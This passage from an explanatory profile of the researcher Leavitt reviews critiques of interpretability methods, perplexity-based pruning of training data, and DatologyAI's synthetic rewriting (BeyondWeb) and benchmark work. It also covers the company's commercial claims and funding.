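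Practice has changed less. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) wrote that researchers had commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and they cited 2020 work by Leavitt and Morcos among examples of interpretations that fail basic checks. They want researchers to treat any description of a network's parts as a guess until it predicts something, such as the effect of changing a component. They also recommend a stricter test, in which researchers build a replacement part by hand from the explanation and see whether the network still works.

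Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, applied the position paper's standard most directly. They judged that causal methods, which intervene on parts of a network, come closer to it than heatmaps do, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. But an intervention often changes unintended behaviours as well, or works on some inputs and fails on similar ones. Several features may also explain the same behaviour equally well. Suppose that in a translation model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a unit becomes active before the model chooses a masculine word. The unit could represent "doctor" or "male", and a researcher could distinguish the two only with an example outside that data, such as a man who is not a doctor.

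Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None met all three conditions, and attention maps met none of them. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but there is also experimental evidence against attention maps. In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), the maps still looked linguistically structured under perturbation, much as saliency maps had kept their appearance when a network's weights were randomized.

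*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes related demands in statistical terms, though its main text doesn't mention the 2020 position paper. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using a standard analysis. In the paper's equivalent, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activity of a BERT model with random weights. The paper proposes running every analysis on randomized networks too. Twenty are enough for a basic test, because the probability of the trained network beating them all by chance is at most 1 in 21.

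In the 2020 paper, Leavitt and Morcos wanted hypotheses that an experiment could eliminate. But large networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations may survive every test. *The Dead Salmons* goes further than the 2020 paper by recommending that researchers report all of these explanations instead of picking one.

### Room for exploration

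Leavitt and Morcos described intuition as the starting point for research, and allowed that a method may be useful for suggesting an idea even if other methods have to test it. *The Dead Salmons* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements. The BERT study supports this view, since researchers noticed the grammatical attention heads by examining trained models years before anyone suppressed the pattern during training.

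Still, a method defended as a source of hypotheses should supply good ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that read a language model's internal activity. They first collected odd behaviours and found causes by editing prompts. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour, with or without the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. The test repeats earlier experiments that used saliency maps with human viewers, but replaces the viewers with an AI model.

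The tools might still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, so Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In each case, the AI model Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases is a small sample, and a tool may still help by picking the right guess out of many plausible ones. The same kinds of tools have helped to uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. But for behaviours that arise naturally, the evidence that the tools are useful for generating hypotheses is weak so far.

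### Safety and risk

There is little public record of Leavitt's views on AI risk, safety and governance. The one clear statement is in the position paper, where he and Morcos note that researchers had applied saliency methods to medical imaging and warn that the methods "present a significant safety risk if deployed uncritically". A doctor might trust a diagnosis because the saliency map highlights a plausible part of the scan, even though an untrained network would have produced nearly the same map. The warning is about misplaced trust in an explanation, so it doesn't show what Leavitt thinks about the dangers of more capable AI or how governments should regulate it.

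## What has he done at MosaicML and DatologyAI?

According to the Kempner Institute, MosaicML's chief scientist, Jonathan Frankle, led the company's work on cheaper training. Leavitt's papers from these years had the same aim. Two that he co-authored, from 2022 and 2023, examined distillation as a way to shorten training. In distillation, a network learns partly by imitating another network's outputs. A third paper, published in 2024, examined changing the number of words hidden from a masked language model over the course of training.

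As head of data research, Leavitt also worked on saving money by getting models to learn as much from less text, which takes fewer training steps. His main paper on this appeared in May 2024, after Databricks bought MosaicML and he moved to DatologyAI.

### Letting a small model choose the text

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so the loss is high when the model is surprised. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text:

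perplexity = e^(average loss)

A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used this score to prune training data:

1. They trained a small reference model, with 125 million parameters (adjustable weights), on 26 billion tokens drawn at random from a dataset.
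2. They used it to compute the perplexity of every text in the rest of the dataset.
3. They kept half of the texts: those with the lowest, the middle or the highest perplexity.
4. They trained a new model, with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters, on what was left.

It isn't obvious which half to keep, because low-perplexity text may be clean or too repetitive to learn much from, and high-perplexity text may be rich or garbage. Ankner and colleagues therefore tried all three rules on two very different datasets. The Pile combines 22 sources, including legal text, scientific papers and code, and only 16 percent of it is general web pages, whereas Dolma is 81 percent web pages.

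They tested the models on 33 question-answering tasks and rescaled the scores so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The table gives the averages for the 1-billion-parameter models.

| Texts kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle perplexity | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The best rule for the Pile was to keep the hardest texts, while for Dolma it was to keep texts of medium difficulty. Dolma's best rule gave no benefit on the Pile. Ankner and colleagues have no theory that predicts the right rule for a new dataset, so a developer has to find it by experiment. But the rules they found with smaller models also helped larger ones, so the search takes less computation.

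Pruning raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average score by 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma. Models trained on the pruned data matched the ordinary ones in 31 percent fewer steps on the Pile and 12 percent fewer on Dolma. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token for training, two for reading), training the small model and scoring the text with it takes about 5 percent as much compute as training the 3-billion-parameter model.

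Some scores fell, which the averages don't show. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on symbolic problem solving dropped from 4.88 to 2.91 on the Pile and from 4.40 to 3.30 on Dolma. Pruning had cut the Pile's shares of GitHub code and of papers from ArXiv and PubMed Central to a third or less of their original size. That may be the reason for the drop on the Pile, though Ankner and colleagues left the question to future work. A company building a coding model would have to be careful with this method.

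Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) found in *When Less is More* that larger reference models are better at choosing training data. They compared models with between 124 million and 52 billion parameters, and their best result with the largest had a perplexity 2.2 percent better than their best with the smallest. This is compatible with the findings of Ankner and colleagues, since a small model can be good enough to help even if a large one would do better. The two papers also used different measures. Marion and colleagues compared the final models by perplexity, whereas Ankner and colleagues found that pruning could worsen a model's perplexity on held-out text (from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile) while improving its answers to questions.

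*Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024), a small outside test, found that perplexity pruning helped but was not the best method. The researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on web text and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on a different collection. Perplexity was 90.2 with all the training data, 93.4 after they removed a random fifth, and 86.9 after they removed a fifth by perplexity. Pruning with a score based on information entropy lowered it to 83.8.

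Leavitt is listed fifth among six authors on *Perplexed by Perplexity*, and is the only one who gave DatologyAI as his affiliation. The others were at Databricks. Ankner and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

### The case for DatologyAI

DatologyAI was partly inspired by MosaicML. Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm that backed DatologyAI, recalls approaching Morcos to discuss a "Mosaic for data". Morcos then recruited Leavitt, and the firm says it was impressed by Leavitt's experience of changing training data at Facebook and MosaicML. Morcos became chief executive, Bogdan Gaza chief technology officer and Leavitt chief science officer.

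DatologyAI sells data curation, which means choosing, filtering, mixing and rewriting the data a model trains on. According to AI Engineer's *AI training-data curation*, the company works on public web data and data that customers own or license, but does not sell data.

DatologyAI argues that better data can replace computing power. The cost of training a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it reads, so a model that reaches the same accuracy on half the tokens costs about half as much to train. The developer can also spend the same amount and get a better model, or train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. DatologyAI advertises savings of half or more on running costs. Radical Ventures, another investor, goes further on its page *DatologyAI* and asserts that data generally matters far more to a model's performance than its architecture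 does.

Both have a financial interest in that being true. Perplexity pruning, which Leavitt worked on with researchers at another company, reduced training steps for the larger models by 12 to 31 percent. DatologyAI reports much bigger savings, and its most detailed evidence for them concerns rewriting.

### Rewriting the web

Developers of large models are running short of good web text, and repeating the same text helps less each time. They can add synthetic data, which is text written by a language model. A large model can write textbooks and stories from its own knowledge, as in the public dataset Cosmopedia, but this is expensive and can reproduce the model's errors and gaps. A smaller model can instead rewrite existing web pages, since the facts come from the page and the model only has to change the form. Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with a method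 called WRAP, and reported that it made training more than three times as fast.

Maini and Vineeth Dorna later led the research for DatologyAI's version, which they and their colleagues described in *BeyondWeb* (2025). The process starts with good documents selected from DCLM, a public collection of web text. Language models then turn these documents into questions and answers, give them the tone of a lesson, or restructure them to fit more information into fewer words. A rambling blog post about bicycle repair might become a set of questions and answers about chains and brakes. The paper describes these strategies only in outline, and the system that carries them out is also the company's product.

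Maini and colleagues compared BeyondWeb with RedPajama, which is web text with little filtering, and with Cosmopedia, WRAP and Nemotron-Synth. Nemotron-Synth consists of high-quality pages that Nvidia selected and rewrote. For the synthetic datasets, they mixed 40 percent synthetic text with 60 percent RedPajama. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on 14 tests.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
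|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| WRAP | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-Synth | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The 3-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb did better than every 8-billion-parameter model except the one trained on Nemotron-Synth. The 8-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the results of training on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7-fold speed-up, and 66.2 billion to match Nemotron-Synth, a 2.7-fold speed-up.

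The second figure is the better guide to what the method adds, because Maini and colleagues chose RedPajama for how little curation it has had. Two of the other synthetic datasets were also at a disadvantage. The WRAP text came from ordinary RedPajama pages, while BeyondWeb started from selected ones, so that comparison mixes the effect of rewriting with the effect of selection. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the smallest model, with its trillion-token budget, went through it about 15 times. Nemotron-Synth had neither problem, and BeyondWeb still led it by 2.0 to 3.1 points. Both speed-ups are measured only in training tokens and leave out the work of selecting and rewriting the text, although a company can use the same rewritten text for many models.

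### What makes rewritten text useful?

Maini and colleagues then ran smaller experiments to find out where the benefit comes from. Most used a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, half from the web and half synthetic. The model scored 45.5 percent when trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text, and 50.4 percent when BeyondWeb replaced the second pass.

Some of the gain comes from condensing text. Using an 8-billion-parameter model simply to summarise web pages raised the score to 46.7, close to the 47.1 from Cosmopedia, whose texts came from a much larger model. Source quality also matters. Rewriting good pages gave 49.2 and rewriting ordinary ones gave 48.6, even though the good pages were already in the training mix and the ordinary ones would have added new material.

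Matching the style of the training text to how models are later used helped only slightly. People mostly use language models in conversation, but only about 3 percent of web text is conversational. Raising that share to 20 percent in the training data lifted accuracy from 43.2 to 44.0 on a slightly different version of the tests, and raising it to 50 percent added another 0.1. Variety mattered more in long training runs. Text rewritten only as questions and answers gave an early boost that levelled off, while BeyondWeb's lead over RedPajama kept growing.

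The choice of rewriting model made little difference. Models from four families produced data that scored between 48.9 and 49.9, and the best data came from OLMo-2-7B, which itself had the lowest test scores of the four. Larger rewriters produced better data, but the score rose by less each time, from 47.3 with 1 billion parameters to 48.8 with 3 billion and 49.2 with 8 billion. If these results hold more widely, rewriting trillions of tokens does not require an expensive model. Maini and colleagues caution that they may not hold for more sophisticated methods or harder tests.

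The boldest conclusion is that synthetic data can break through the "data wall", the limit set by the supply of good text. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of real text, with no repetition, scored 46.2 percent, well below the 50.4 percent BeyondWeb reached with half as much real text. But the models that generate synthetic text were trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and some of that information may end up in the text they generate. Maini and colleagues raise this problem for another experiment, in which a model continued unfinished documents. It also applies to BeyondWeb, though perhaps less strongly, because a model rewriting a document has a complete source to follow.

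They also conclude that there is "no silver bullet" and that good results require expertise in many things. This conclusion suits a company that sells such expertise, and their results only partly support it. With a single rewriting prompt and good source pages, the model reached 49.2 percent, achieving about three quarters of BeyondWeb's total gain. The more elaborate recipe may be worthwhile mainly in long training runs, where variety matters more.

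The contribution note lists Leavitt under "Leadership" with Gaza and Morcos, and credits Maini and Dorna with the core research. He therefore helped direct the work, but the note does not credit him with running the experiments.

### Tests, languages and specialists

DatologyAI published at least four more papers in the first half of 2026. The first applies curation to tests instead of training data. In *DatBench*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined the benchmarks that researchers use for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Without the pictures, models could still answer more than 70 percent of the questions in one popular test, VQA-v2, because they can guess, for example, that a banana is yellow. Multiple choice also inflated scores. On a test of science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.6 to 40.5 percent when the models had to produce answers themselves.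 Joshi and colleagues released their cleaned-up tests, so other researchers can check this work more easily than the company's claims about its training data. The paper again lists Leavitt under "Leadership".

He has the same credit in Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues' *ÜberWeb* (2026), which is about training in many languages. Carranza and colleagues blame poor data for the frequent finding that adding languages to a model makes it worse at each one. Many researchers had thought that the languages were competing for the model's limited capacity. Carranza and colleagues trained models on half English and half another language, and curated only the English half. Performance in the other language rose in 12 of 13 cases, by an average of 3.9 percent relative to the baseline. Curating both halves raised it by 16.9 percent. The baseline was respectable, because its "uncurated" text came from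 public collections that other researchers had already filtered heavily.

The same project produced a collection of 20 trillion tokens, 17 trillion of which were used to train Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model. This is evidence that the method works at a commercial scale, but it is weaker evidence of how much curation contributed, since a single model offers no comparison with the same model trained on other data.

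*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which credits the DatologyAI team as a whole, is about building models for narrow fields. Companies usually do this by finetuning, which means training a general model further on their own data. The researchers instead mixed the specialist data into the general training from the start, as up to 5 percent of the text, and then finetuned as usual. On mathematical proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than an ordinary one with 3 billion. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, the method closed only 23 percent of the gap between the two sizes.

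The paper's cost calculation is less favourable to the approach than the title suggests. Training a small model from scratch costs more at first than finetuning a larger existing one. The researchers estimate that the small model becomes cheaper overall only after it has processed about a trillion tokens in use, so finetuning may still cost less for a company with modest traffic.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (May 2026) compares vision-language models trained on DatologyAI's curated data with models trained on a public dataset, MAmmoTH-VL, using the same amount of computing power. The researchers evaluated the models on DatBench and on 20 public tests, which are a useful safeguard when a company is evaluating its own data.

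### The company in late 2026

DatologyAI now sells its system as Curation Studio, a guided version with presets and automation that it says suits teams "from beginners to experts". In December 2026, PYMNTS's *DatologyAI Raises $100 Million to Build Enterprise AI Models* (2026) reported a Series B funding round to expand the platform, which helps companies build specialised models from their own data. The argument in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* is meant for these companies, many of which will have to decide whether they would use a model enough to justify training it.
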